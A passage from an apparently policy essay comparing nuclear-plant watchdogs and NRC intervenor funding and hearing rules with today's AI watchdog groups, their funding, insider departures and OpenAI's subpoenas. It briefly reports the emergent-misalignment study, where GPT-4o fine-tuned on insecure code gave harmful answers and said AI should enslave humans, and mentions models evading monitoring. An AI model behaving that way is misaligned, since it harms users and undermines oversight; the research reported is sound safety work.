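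By Lochbaum's account, the NRC dismissed their report without noticing that a copy shop had left out about half of it. The two men wrote to governors, senators and congressional committees, and eventually got a public meeting. Susquehanna's owner agreed to keep the two reactors' pools connected, so that either reactor's systems could cool both, and to install better instruments. Lochbaum complained that little or nothing changed at similar plants. He was also sometimes wrong. In April 2011 he wrote that fuel in at least two pools at Fukushima in Japan appeared to have overheated, but later inspections did not support this.

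After the publicity about Susquehanna, nuclear workers around the country called Lochbaum. One did not want to risk his own job, but thought Lochbaum could raise the problem for him because Lochbaum's career was "already toast". But Lochbaum told Nuclear News (2008), the magazine of the American Nuclear Society, that he had no trouble finding work in the industry for another three years. The Salem plant hired him to examine its fuel pool on the grounds that nobody would be tougher on it. He joined the Union of Concerned Scientists in autumn 1996.

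### Groups without an expert

Most citizen groups had nobody like Pollard or Lochbaum. In *Citizens Groups and the Nuclear Power Controversy* (1974), Steven Ebbin and Raphael Kasper, policy researchers at George Washington University, examined how such groups found and used technical information in the reactor disputes of the early 1970s. They reported that the groups were badly short of money, time and willing experts. The company and the government's staff had usually settled the technical questions between themselves before the hearing began, and Ebbin and Kasper concluded that intervenors had very little chance of changing the result. An appeal board of the Atomic Energy Commission wrote the same year that public participation had often been of real help to licensing. Both judgements could be right, since a group could expose a weakness in the safety case and still fail to stop the licence.

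Willing experts were scarce partly because those who understood reactors tended to depend on the industry or the government for their living. *Advice and Dissent*, a 1974 book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, pointed out that scientists' usual funders were the institutions whose policies they might have to challenge. However, *Working with citizens' groups* (Sullivan, 1974) described several organisations that helped scientists who wanted to advise local campaigns.

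### Why one engineer could do so much

For about four decades, the Union of Concerned Scientists relied on Pollard and then Lochbaum as its nuclear safety engineer. When Pollard retired, the group's board wondered whether to replace him. One engineer could cover the industry because so much of the necessary knowledge was public and stayed useful for years.

Universities taught reactor engineering. Lochbaum earned a degree in it from the University of Tennessee, where he learned the basic physics and design methods before he signed a contract with any plant. A watchdog group could also look for a professor who knew the subject. The government published many technical reports on reactor safety, and a new recruit could read the public file on each plant.

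Lochbaum found the Susquehanna problem at one plant, but about 35 boiling-water reactors were running in the United States, and nearly all kept their used fuel inside the reactor building. What he learned was therefore useful at many other sites. The fleet also changed slowly, so his knowledge from 1992 still mattered in 2011.

In 1998 he published a scorecard of 10 plants after following them for about 14 months. He recognised that it would make every plant look bad, because operators had to report problems but not successes. But the bias applied to all 10, so he thought the comparison could still be informative. The Surry plant in Virginia came top and also produced the cheapest electricity, which suggested that it hadn't kept its costs low by neglecting safety. He needed no confidential files for the scorecard, but he depended on a law that required operators to report their failures.

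The industry took such work seriously enough to argue with it. When the Union of Concerned Scientists ranked new reactor designs, some utilities called to tell the group to check its maths because their preferred design was just as good. Lochbaum said none of them persuaded him.

### Who works for the AI watchdogs

The Midas Project has only a handful of staff. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, previously campaigned on animal welfare, where activists often hold companies to their public promises. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher, ran AI Lab Watch largely by himself. SaferAI has roughly a dozen people, some with experience of risk management in other industries. The Future of Life Institute has a few dozen, but many work on policy, communications and grants. By comparison, OpenAI had about 4,000 employees at the end of 2025.

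These backgrounds suit much of the watchdogs' work. Someone who has run a corporate campaign may be better than an engineer at spotting that a company has quietly changed a promise. The groups are less able to challenge technical claims, such as a company's claim that its monitoring would catch a model trying to evade control. For that, a group needs someone who has built such a monitor or tried to get past one, and most people with recent experience work for the developers.

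Technical experts are expensive to hire. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee. A non-profit has no shares to offer, so a researcher who joined one would give up most of their income even if it matched their salary. Some people accept this, and a few have already made enough money in the industry to work for less. But a former employee who still owns shares in a developer has a stake in its success, and a watchdog that hires one should disclose that.

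Experts also need computing time. Asking a chatbot a few hundred questions costs very little, but a serious test of an agent may run for hours and need many repetitions. In 2025 a group led from Princeton University spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine sets of tests. OpenAI's programme for outside researchers has offered up to $1,000 in free use. Developers can run the same tests on their own computers without paying the retail price and repeat them on every version they train.

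People may cost even more than computing. To measure how long tasks take humans, METR collected 563 attempts by skilled people, totaling more than 1,500 hours. A trial in the summer of 2025 recruited 153 novices to test whether AI helped them with laboratory work related to making a virus. Overall, the group with AI did no better at completing the main tasks than the group with only the internet. The trial shows that outsiders with enough money can produce the kind of evidence companies often leave out, though the models it tested already had successors by the time the results came out.

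### What only the companies know

Universities teach the basic methods of AI, and a graduate student can build a small language model from published papers. But leading developers stopped describing their best models in detail some years ago. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it left the model's size, training data and training method out of the technical report, citing competition and safety.

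Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August, thinks AI companies' secrecy now extends to how fast they are progressing. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that a company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing". He wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving and how close they are to AI that improves itself, and to report near misses. He joined the evaluator METR, so he still uses his knowledge of frontier AI outside the company. METR can also keep that knowledge current, for instance through its staff who now work inside Anthropic.

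Open-weight models partly make up for the lack of access. Some developers publish much more than the weights. In 2025, DeepSeek described how it trained its R1 reasoning model, and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, also releases the training data and code for its Olmo models. Outsiders can use this material to study how a behaviour develops during training, which is impossible with a closed model.

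In early 2025, researchers at universities and small non-profits found an important problem in GPT-4o that developers had apparently missed. They used a service that OpenAI sold to customers to train the model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. It then began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment" and found a weaker version of it in an open-weight model. Only OpenAI could look for the cause inside GPT-4o, and a few months later it identified a pattern of internal activity associated with the change.

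Academic research is best at finding general weaknesses like this one. It can't establish whether a particular company's safeguards work, because those depend on private data, filters and monitoring. Open-weight models also tend to trail the strongest closed ones, so a dangerous ability may appear in a company's model before outsiders have a comparable one to study. Publication also takes time, so a paper on last year's model can still explain how a type of failure arises but may be a poor guide to how often the current model fails.

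### What former employees can say

Former employees know some of what papers and open models leave out. They can explain which tests the staff trusted, who could delay a launch, and what the careful wording of a system card probably means. But confidentiality agreements and trade secret law generally still bind them after they leave. They can give opinions, use their general skills, and discuss anything the company has published. They take a serious legal risk if they give a watchdog internal test results or describe an unpublished training method.

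In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI staff had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. The terms also forbade them to mention the promise. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the shares were worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the report, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised, and the company released most former employees from the terms. That July, Anthropic admitted that some of its own severance agreements had contained similar clauses and said it would not enforce them. Without such clauses, former employees are freer to criticise the companies, but their confidentiality agreements still apply.

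California's SB 53 overrides confidentiality agreements in a few situations. Employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents may report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response.

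The protection does not cover disclosures to reporters or watchdogs. It also leaves out many of the people who build the models, unless their jobs include handling safety risks. A broader California law protects any employee who tells the authorities about suspected lawbreaking, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

Nuclear workers have wider protection. In 1978, two years after Pollard and the General Electric engineers resigned, Congress barred plant owners and their contractors from punishing employees who raise safety concerns. The protection isn't limited to people with safety jobs, and it covers evidence to Congress as well as complaints to the NRC. A worker who reports a cracked pipe also probably has a regulation about pipes to cite and an inspector who can go and look, which an AI researcher usually lacks.

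### The departures of 2026

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning from Anthropic in September. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces a statement in which he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He accused both of racing towards AI that could improve itself beyond human abilities.

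Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that this time senior people still working at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Outsiders rarely get such confirmation from someone with current access. But the endorsements supported a judgement about the overall danger and gave watchdogs no test result or document to check. Time had made a similar complaint about the General Electric engineers.

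David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and led the drafting of its Preparedness Framework, so he knew the material watchdogs rely on. He left the company and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* summarises his argument that AI companies should have layers of redundant safeguards, as nuclear plants do, so that an ordinary human mistake can't lead to disaster. He blamed this year's mistakes on how quickly and flexibly people in the industry work. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

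Someone with Robinson's experience could help a watchdog a great deal without revealing secrets, for example by suggesting which questions a safety report should answer or which vague phrases deserve a follow-up. That advice would become less useful as OpenAI changed its models and procedures, though probably more slowly than Coxon's knowledge of pretraining would. SB 53 would probably have protected Robinson if he had reported a qualifying danger to the attorney general, since safety reports were his job, but it is less certain that the law would have protected Coxon.

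### Whether to leave or stay

In an open letter published in Transformer on 8 October, Yoshua Bengio (2026), one of the pioneers of modern AI, told researchers that they should leave the frontier companies if they truly put safety first. He argued that safety teams are not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also said he did not expect adequate government regulation in time.

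He also conceded that employees who stay have "vastly more information and resources than the public does". They can see a model before release, examine its internal workings and fix a fault that outsiders don't know about. Benton says his former colleagues also argue that if they leave, less conscientious people may take their places. That argument is hard to test, and it can justify staying in almost any circumstances. The argument for leaving is also hard to test, because nobody knows how many resignations would make a company slow down.

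The incidents at OpenAI this summer give some support to both sides. An internal team noticed early signs of the trouble that led to the Hugging Face attack. No outsider could have noticed them, but the company did not act on them in time. More safety staff might have helped, or they might have run into the same problem. Bengio also had a particular employer in mind, LawZero, the Montreal non-profit he founded to try to build safe AI. Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to it. A researcher who joins LawZero may do valuable work, but public watchdogs would still have no one to read system cards.

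Watchdogs probably need help from both former insiders and current employees. Lochbaum was useful partly because he understood plants himself, and partly because people still working in them called him. An AI researcher who talks to outsiders in the same way takes a considerable risk. On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. It said they had violated policies on handling sensitive information, and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said the company had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI has not said publicly what information was involved, so outsiders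 can't tell whether the researchers were careless with it. Their former colleagues may well hesitate to talk even to evaluators the company has invited.

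## Who pays for outside scrutiny?

Intervenors in American reactor cases pay their own lawyers and experts, and federal law bars the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) from reimbursing them. The groups that watch AI developers rely mostly on donations. Much of the money in their field comes from a few rich people, some of whom have invested in those developers.

### The price of contesting a licence

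Environmental Law Reporter's *Agency Funding of Indigent Public Interest Intervenors in Administrative Proceedings* (1976) put lawyers' fees in a complicated agency case at over $100,000 and expert witnesses at another $40,000 to $50,000. The figures came from a 1972 law review article and described agency proceedings in general. Consumer prices have risen about eightfold since 1972, so the lawyers would cost more than $800,000 today and the experts $320,000 to $400,000.

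When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed its faster hearing procedure in March 2026, it made its own estimates of the average cost of a case under the old rules.

| | Hours | Hourly rate | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petitioner | 1,950 | $296 | $577,000 |
| Applicant | 3,925 | $459 | $1.8 million |
| NRC staff, as a party to the case | 4,150 | $158 | $656,000 |
| NRC judges and appeals staff | 4,700 | $158 | $743,000 |

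The petitioner's figure is little more than an informed guess, because the NRC has no data on what petitioners or applicants spend. It assumed that an applicant works nearly as many hours as its own staff, and that a petitioner works about half as many as the applicant.

The average also covers every case in which someone requests a hearing, including those where the board denies the request. A group whose request is denied may spend a small fraction of $577,000, while one that goes through an evidentiary hearing probably spends much more. The 1972 figures, over $1.1 million in today's money, may be a better guide to the cost of a case with a full hearing.

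Legal fees account for most of the cost. The NRC assumed that lawyers do a quarter of the petitioner's work at $734 an hour, the average in a government table of fees for complex litigation in Washington. That comes to about $358,000. A group with a pro bono lawyer can therefore contest a licence for much less, though it still has to find engineers.

A company planning to spend billions of dollars on a reactor can treat $1.8 million as a minor expense, but a local citizen group may not raise $577,000 even over several years.

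The NRC expected its faster procedure to save everyone money, especially applicants. It estimated that the March proposal would save applicants $21.5 million over five years and petitioners $2.7 million. Petitioners would have worked fewer hours, but the proposal also required organisations to use lawyers, which would have raised petitioners' average hourly cost to $328. The final rule still lets non-lawyers represent themselves, Gayed reports, and the NRC now expects applicants to save $33.1 million.

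### Why the NRC refused to pay

The United States came fairly close to paying intervenors in the 1970s. In 1974 the Senate passed a version of the law creating the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that would have let the new agency pay them. The House version had no such provision, and negotiators left it out of the final bill. They said that they were not deciding the question, and that nothing in the Atomic Energy Act appeared to prevent such payments. That November the Atomic Energy Commission tentatively agreed that it had the power to make them.

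Judge J. Skelly Wright of the federal appeals court in Washington wrote in 1975 that it was "unrealistic to expect public interest litigants to underwrite the expense" of the evidence their cases normally require. His colleague David Bazelon wrote that a society relying on objectors to protect its safety had to help them state their case. Congress had just given the Federal Trade Commission $1 million to fund participants in the agency's rulemaking.

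Opponents replied that Congress had given the NRC the job of protecting the public and that intervenors had contributed little. They also expected paid intervenors to cause costly delays. Supporters thought a thorough hearing at the start might save time, because fewer objectors would go to court once construction was under way.

Two court decisions in 1975 then made the NRC doubt its authority to fund intervenors. The decisions concerned orders making one party pay another's lawyers, not agencies spending their own money, but the NRC asked the Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit office, for advice. His February 1976 opinion, *B-92288*, took no position on whether such funding was desirable, but found that the NRC could legally provide it under certain conditions.

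He described the conditions for payment in two ways. In one passage, the NRC could pay a group only if it needed that group to reach its decision. In another, the NRC could pay a group that could not afford to take part if its participation was necessary to represent opposing views adequately.

The NRC adopted the stricter version. In November 1976 it announced that it could not imagine a case that would qualify, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *NRC Declines to Fund Indigent Participants in Agency Proceedings* (1977). It said elected politicians should decide the matter, and advised Congress against a general funding programme. The NRC doubted that paid intervenors would contribute much more than unpaid ones, because it considered reactor technology well advanced and its own staff diligent in examining every application. It also expected a programme to cause delays and cost perhaps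 several million dollars. It thought a request for help from the national groups showed only that they preferred to spend their money on something else.

The NRC made one exception, asking Congress for $200,000 to help poor groups take part in its proceeding on whether power reactors could widely use fuel containing plutonium. President Carter turned against recycling plutonium the following April, and the NRC ended the proceeding in December 1977.

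Commissioner Victor Gilinsky dissented. He thought some groups could meet even the strict test, and the NRC should ask Congress for authority to fund others. In his experience, outsiders had pushed the agency into necessary action and shown it problems from angles its staff had missed. The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 made the majority's confidence in the staff's reviews look misplaced, although nobody can know whether a funded intervenor would have found the weaknesses that led to the accident.

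### The ban in appropriations law

In its spending act for fiscal year 1981, Congress barred the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) from using the money to "pay the expenses of, or otherwise compensate, parties intervening" in its proceedings. The ban also covered free hearing transcripts, so the NRC stopped giving them to intervenors soon after it had started.

*B-208637.2* (1988), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office, recounts this history. The decision concerned the Equal Access to Justice Act, which lets someone who defeats the government recover legal costs if the government's position was not substantially justified. GAO had ruled in 1983 that the ban stopped the NRC from making such payments to intervenors in its own hearings, and an appeals court agreed in 1986. Congress widened the ban for 1988 to cover intervenors' appeals to the courts.

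The Union of Concerned Scientists nevertheless received $60,513 that year. A court had awarded it the money after the group persuaded it to strike down an NRC rule on when the agency could require changes to existing plants. The NRC argued that the group counted as an intervenor, but GAO disagreed because the group had only commented on the rule before suing. A group can thus recover its costs for defeating an NRC rule in court, but not for exposing a defect in a particular reactor at a licensing hearing.

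Congress originally had to renew the ban each year. *Public Law 102-377* (1992) extended it to all "subsequent" Energy and Water Development appropriations acts. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) still lists the NRC among the agencies funded by this annual bill, so the ban appears to remain in force. The 1992 wording leaves out the sentence about court appeals, so an intervenor that beats the NRC in court may have a better claim to its court costs than it would have had in 1988.

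Saving taxpayers' money is a weak argument for the ban. Under the 1992 act, fees and charges, mostly on the nuclear industry, were to cover about $514 million of the NRC's $535 million budget, and the agency still recovers most of its costs this way. The NRC estimated that petitioners in all contested cases together would have spent about $8.7 million a year under the old hearing rules, so reimbursing all of them would have taken less than 1 per cent of its present budget. A stronger argument is that payments would encourage more and longer cases, though a scheme could limit this by paying only for useful work.

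### How California and Canada pay

Since the 1980s, California has compensated groups that represent customers in cases before its Public Utilities Commission, which sets electricity and gas rates. A group must announce early in the case that it intends to claim compensation, and show that taking part would cause it significant financial hardship. Once the commission has decided the case, the group has 60 days to submit its bills. The commission awards market rates for lawyers and experts, but only for work that made a "substantial contribution" to the decision. A group can qualify without winning the case, for example if the commission adopts one of its recommendations. The utility pays the award and recovers the money from its customers.

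Awards across all cases often total several million dollars a year. The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group in San Francisco, gets much of its income from them, which lets it keep lawyers and analysts on staff. But a new group has to fund its case for a year or more without knowing whether it will get anything back. In 2013 the state auditor criticised the commission for often paying late.

The scheme covers nuclear plants, but only their economics, because federal law reserves radiation safety for the NRC. A group can collect money for showing the state commission that the Diablo Canyon plant costs customers too much, but it has to pay for its own work if it wants to show the NRC that the plant is unsafe.

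The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, which regulates reactors in Canada, has run a participant funding programme since 2011. It advertises the funding before a hearing, and members of the public, Indigenous communities and non-profits apply with a plan and a budget. A committee from outside the commission's staff reviews the applications. The money can pay for an expert's report, legal advice or travel. The commission recovers most of the cost from the nuclear industry. Awards commonly range from a few thousand to tens of thousands of Canadian dollars, which can pay for a review of one technical question but not for the 1,950 hours in the NRC's estimate.

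| | NRC | California | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the group gets paid | Never | After the decision | The commission approves funding before the hearing |
| What the group must show | – | Hardship and a substantial contribution | A useful plan for taking part |
| Who bears the cost | The group | The utility's customers | Mainly the nuclear industry |
| What the group may argue about | Safety and the environment | Rates and costs | Safety and the environment |

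Canadian intervenors have weaker rights than American ones, though American groups can use theirs only if they can afford to. A typical Canadian intervenor sends in a written submission and speaks for about ten minutes. The commissioners then ask the questions, and the group has no general right to the company's internal documents.

A state that wanted to pay AI watchdogs could copy the Canadian approach more easily than California's. California's commission can judge a group's contribution because it issues a decision in each case, but no agency decides whether a developer may release a model. An agency could still pay a group to review a company's safety framework or system card and publish the result, though SB 53 provides no money for that.

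### What the AI watchdogs spend

American charities have to publish their tax returns, but these usually appear a year or more late, and some AI watchdogs are only a few years old. Their staff numbers give a rough idea of what they spend now. If each employee costs $200,000 a year, including rent and other overheads, the Midas Project would need about $1 million for five people, SaferAI about $2.4 million for a dozen, and the Future of Life Institute $6 million to $8 million for 30 to 40. The Future of Life Institute also spends heavily on grants and public campaigns, so its budget is larger than this.

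Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing of 2 November. That is about $7.7 million an hour. The estimated staff costs of all three groups for a year equal an hour and a half of that revenue. If the true total for all AI watchdogs were $100 million, which is probably far too high, it would equal 13 hours of revenue.

Revenue exaggerates the difference in one respect, because Anthropic spends much of its revenue on computing and little on arguing with critics. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that in a reactor case, the petitioner spends about a third as much as the applicant on the same dispute. No comparable figure exists for AI, because developers seldom have to answer a watchdog's objections.

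### Donors with a stake in the companies

The Future of Life Institute, one of the field's best-known watchdogs, is much richer than the others because of one donor's gift. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it holdings in another cryptocurrency that the institute valued at about $665 million. The gift freed it from the constant fundraising that occupies most non-profits.

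Some donors to watchdog groups have ties to AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and has given money to many AI safety groups. He also led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015 and later founded xAI, which competes with OpenAI.

Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is probably the largest funder of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and says he has moved his stake into a non-profit vehicle. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic used to match the shares that early employees pledged to charity,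 so some safety groups may have a financial interest in its share price even if Anthropic has never paid them.

Critics suspect that this money skews assessments in favour of Anthropic, or towards alarming predictions and away from everyday harms such as biased hiring software. Anthropic came top of the AI Safety Index, but the institute also gave an F to xAI, a former donor's company, and the academics who checked the White House promises put OpenAI first. The companies' published documents also support much of the ranking. Donors may have more influence over which questions a group asks. The Index gives existential safety the same weight as current harms, which a foundation concerned mainly with privacy or jobs would be unlikely to do.

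The groups usually defend themselves by disclosing their donors and refusing money from the companies they assess. The Future of Life Institute says it takes no money from large technology companies. When the Midas Project and another group published a collection of documents about OpenAI in June 2025, they stated that none of OpenAI's competitors had funded it. They also linked to their evidence, which is a better defence because readers can check a quotation without trusting whoever found it. Linking doesn't help with claims that rest on a group's judgement.

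Opponents of nuclear power have had the same problem. In 2012 the Sierra Club, a large environmental organisation, acknowledged taking more than $25 million from people in the natural gas industry, which competes with reactors to supply electricity. The money damaged its reputation. But the source of a group's money matters less in a licensing hearing, where a board tests the evidence, than in a public argument over a scorecard.

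New donors may help. In October 2025 ten foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and the Omidyar Network, pledged $500 million over five years for work on AI's effects on society. Only part of that will go to groups that watch developers, but having several unrelated funders makes it less risky for a watchdog to offend one of them.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

A company can also raise its critics' costs. NBC News reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had used discovery in Musk's lawsuit against it to subpoena at least seven non-profits. Musk was suing to stop OpenAI from restructuring as a more conventional business. The non-profits included the Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute, Encode and the San Francisco Foundation, most of which had criticised the restructuring.

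Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy had served him at home while he and his wife were having dinner. OpenAI wanted to know about Encode's funding and any contact with Musk. It also asked for Calvin's private messages about SB 53, a California bill that Encode was helping to pass. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI had requested documents that would reveal which journalists, congressional offices and former employees his group had talked to about the restructuring.

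Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as a normal part of litigation. He pointed out that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. He said several organisations had begun to oppose the restructuring after Musk sued, and OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Encode and the Midas Project said Musk had not funded them.

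OpenAI had good reason to ask Encode about Musk, since a company facing a lawsuit may want to identify its opponent's allies. The other requests are much harder to defend, because Encode's messages about SB 53 had no obvious bearing on whether OpenAI had broken its promises to Musk. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not "seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

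Encode objected to the request for its private messages, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied. A group still needs a lawyer to write such an objection. At the NRC's estimate of $734 an hour, a week of a lawyer's time costs about $29,000, a serious expense for an organisation with a budget of $1 million. Johnston also said insurers refused to cover the Midas Project afterwards. Former employees may also have become less willing to talk to these groups if they thought OpenAI might obtain their messages.

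The dispute made it harder for the groups to claim neutrality. Encode's leader, Sneha Revanur, helped grade OpenAI for the Future of Life Institute in 2026, after OpenAI had subpoenaed both organisations. Her grades could change the score only slightly, but OpenAI could fairly ask why the institute had chosen her.

### Money in elections

The AI industry spends far more on elections than the watchdogs spend on all their work. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums), said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. It opposes having AI laws that differ from state to state and has campaigned against politicians who sponsor state AI laws, including Alex Bores, an author of New York's AI safety law. Meta has also put tens of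 millions of dollars into its own committees.

Some AI money supports regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. That donation would pay for the Midas Project for about 20 years at its estimated size. Many of the watchdogs' allies welcomed it, but it also gave the watchdogs' opponents another reason to say that calls for regulation serve Anthropic's interests. The watchdogs cannot do the same, because American tax law forbids charities to support or oppose candidates.

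## Who has a legal right to challenge a developer?

People who live near a proposed reactor can demand a hearing before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses it, but nobody has an equivalent right over an AI model. Public officials enforce the new AI laws, so a group that wants to bring its own case has to find an older law that applies. Public Citizen and three other non-profits are trying this in a San Francisco court, asking a judge to stop the leading companies from developing more advanced models.

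### The right to a nuclear hearing

Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to hold a hearing before it grants, amends, suspends or revokes a licence if "any person whose interest may be affected" requests one. The NRC writes the rules for requesting a hearing, but it can't use them to exclude issues material to its decision. In 1984 a federal appeals court struck down a rule that excluded the results of emergency drills from licensing hearings, because the NRC itself treated those results as material.

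A petitioner has to show standing. Living within about 50 miles of a new reactor is usually enough. For a small change to an existing licence, neighbours normally have to show that the change itself could affect people outside the plant. Section 2.309 in the eCFR exempts a state, local government or federally recognised tribe from proving standing if the plant is within its boundaries. A board can also admit someone without standing who would help it build a sound record, but only if another petitioner has already won a hearing. A national group with a good engineer and no local members might be admitted this way.

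The petitioner must also submit at least one contention that passes the six tests in section 2.309. They must state the objection, explain it, support it with facts or expert opinion, and show that it falls within the scope of the case and matters to the NRC's decision. They must also show a genuine dispute with the company, by citing the parts of the application they dispute or identifying something the application should contain but doesn't.

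Suppose a group near a coastal site thinks the company has underestimated the flood a hurricane could cause. A board might admit a contention that cited the company's flood height, supplied an engineer's calculation of a higher one, and explained which safety equipment the extra water would reach. The group doesn't have to prove at this stage that its engineer is right, but a board would reject a contention that merely called the site dangerous.

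But the engineer has to finish the calculation before the deadline. Groups have generally had at least 60 days from the hearing notice. According to Gayed, the rule that took effect on 3 December keeps 60 days for the most complex cases but allows only 45 for most licence renewals and amendments and 30 for the simplest cases.

### How often objectors get a hearing, and what they win

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects hearing requests in roughly 15 licensing cases a year. It expects to grant requests in nine of those cases and to hold an evidentiary hearing in five. The 60 per cent success rate for requests comes from the agency's records of the past 20 years. The other two figures are rougher because they depend on how many companies apply to build reactors and how many of those applications people oppose.

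In the remaining four of the nine cases, the parties or the board would end the dispute before the hearing. This can be a success for the objectors that a count of boards' final rulings would not include. If their contention is that the application lacks a required analysis, for example, the company can end the dispute by supplying it.

Objectors have concentrated on the biggest decisions. They requested hearings on nearly all combined licence applications for large reactors, but they rarely challenge licence amendments. The NRC has granted eight combined licences for large reactors, four of them after an evidentiary hearing. That count excludes failed applications, including one that objectors defeated.

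The application was for a third reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. The French state utility EDF had become the sole owner of UniStar, the company that wanted to build it, and the Atomic Energy Act bars foreign-owned companies from holding a reactor licence. Public Citizen and three other groups raised this in a contention. In 2012 a licensing board ruled UniStar ineligible, and the commissioners upheld the ruling the next year. The groups won on ownership, which they could establish from corporate records, and the board made no finding that the reactor was unsafe. They probably could not win the same way again. In April 2026 the NRC issued a rule exempting companies from countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, including France, according to *Up & Atom*, the nuclear blog of the law firm Morgan Lewis.

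A party that loses before a licensing board can ask the NRC's five commissioners to review the decision. The new rule cuts the deadline for asking from 25 days to 20. After that, the party has 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. Judges defer heavily to the NRC on technical predictions, so intervenors have a better chance when they can show that the agency broke a law or ignored its own procedure.

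Only parties to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensing proceeding can appeal the licensing decision in court. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that Texas could not challenge the NRC's licence for a nuclear waste store in the state, because Texas had only commented on the application and so was not a party. Fasken, a local oil and land company, had requested a hearing, but the NRC refused to admit it as a party. The Court held that Fasken could appeal that refusal but not the licence. A group whose first objection is too weak to get it admitted may therefore also lose its chance to challenge the final decision.

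### The Long Mott permit

On 9 November 2026 the NRC issued a construction permit for the Long Mott plant, next to a Dow chemical complex at Seadrift on the Texas coast. The project is a partnership between Dow and X-energy, a nuclear start-up (Texas Tribune, *Dow gets approval for four advanced nuclear reactors in Texas*, 2026). The permit is the first for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly six decades (Patel, *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow's Xe-100 HTGR*, 2026) and the third for an advanced reactor this year (NRC, 2026).

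San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper, a local environmental group, had petitioned for a hearing in 2025. The group could read the application, rely on members who lived nearby, and submit objections with expert support. The company and the NRC staff then had to respond in writing if they wanted the board to reject those objections. The law doesn't allow the NRC to issue a construction permit while an objection the board has admitted is undecided. By November, nothing the group had raised was blocking the project.

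The group could not get a final ruling on whether the finished reactors would be safe. A construction permit application contains a preliminary design, and the NRC can leave some technical questions until the company applies to operate the plant. Objectors can request another hearing at that stage, but by then the company will have spent heavily on construction.

Trade unions fought this practice in the 1950s over Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit. They argued that the government should settle whether the reactor was safe before construction began. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1961. Fermi 1 started up two years later, and in 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant flow and some of the fuel melted. The piece came from a part the designers had added late, so even a thorough hearing on the original design would probably not have revealed the problem.

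Any party to the Long Mott case has until early January 2027 to ask a federal court to review the permit.

### Petitions to enforce the rules

Section 2.206 of the NRC's rules allows anyone, without showing standing, to ask the agency to modify, suspend or revoke a plant's existing licence or take other enforcement action. The petitioner describes the problem and may address a board of NRC staff. The board recommends whether to accept the petition for review, and a senior official then decides.

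These petitions almost never succeed. In a 2017 audit, the NRC's inspector general found that the agency had issued no orders in response to the 38 petitions filed in fiscal years 2013 to 2016. Petitioners have no right to appeal a refusal to the commissioners, and courts normally won't review one either. Since a 1985 Supreme Court decision, courts have presumed that an agency may choose when to enforce its rules.

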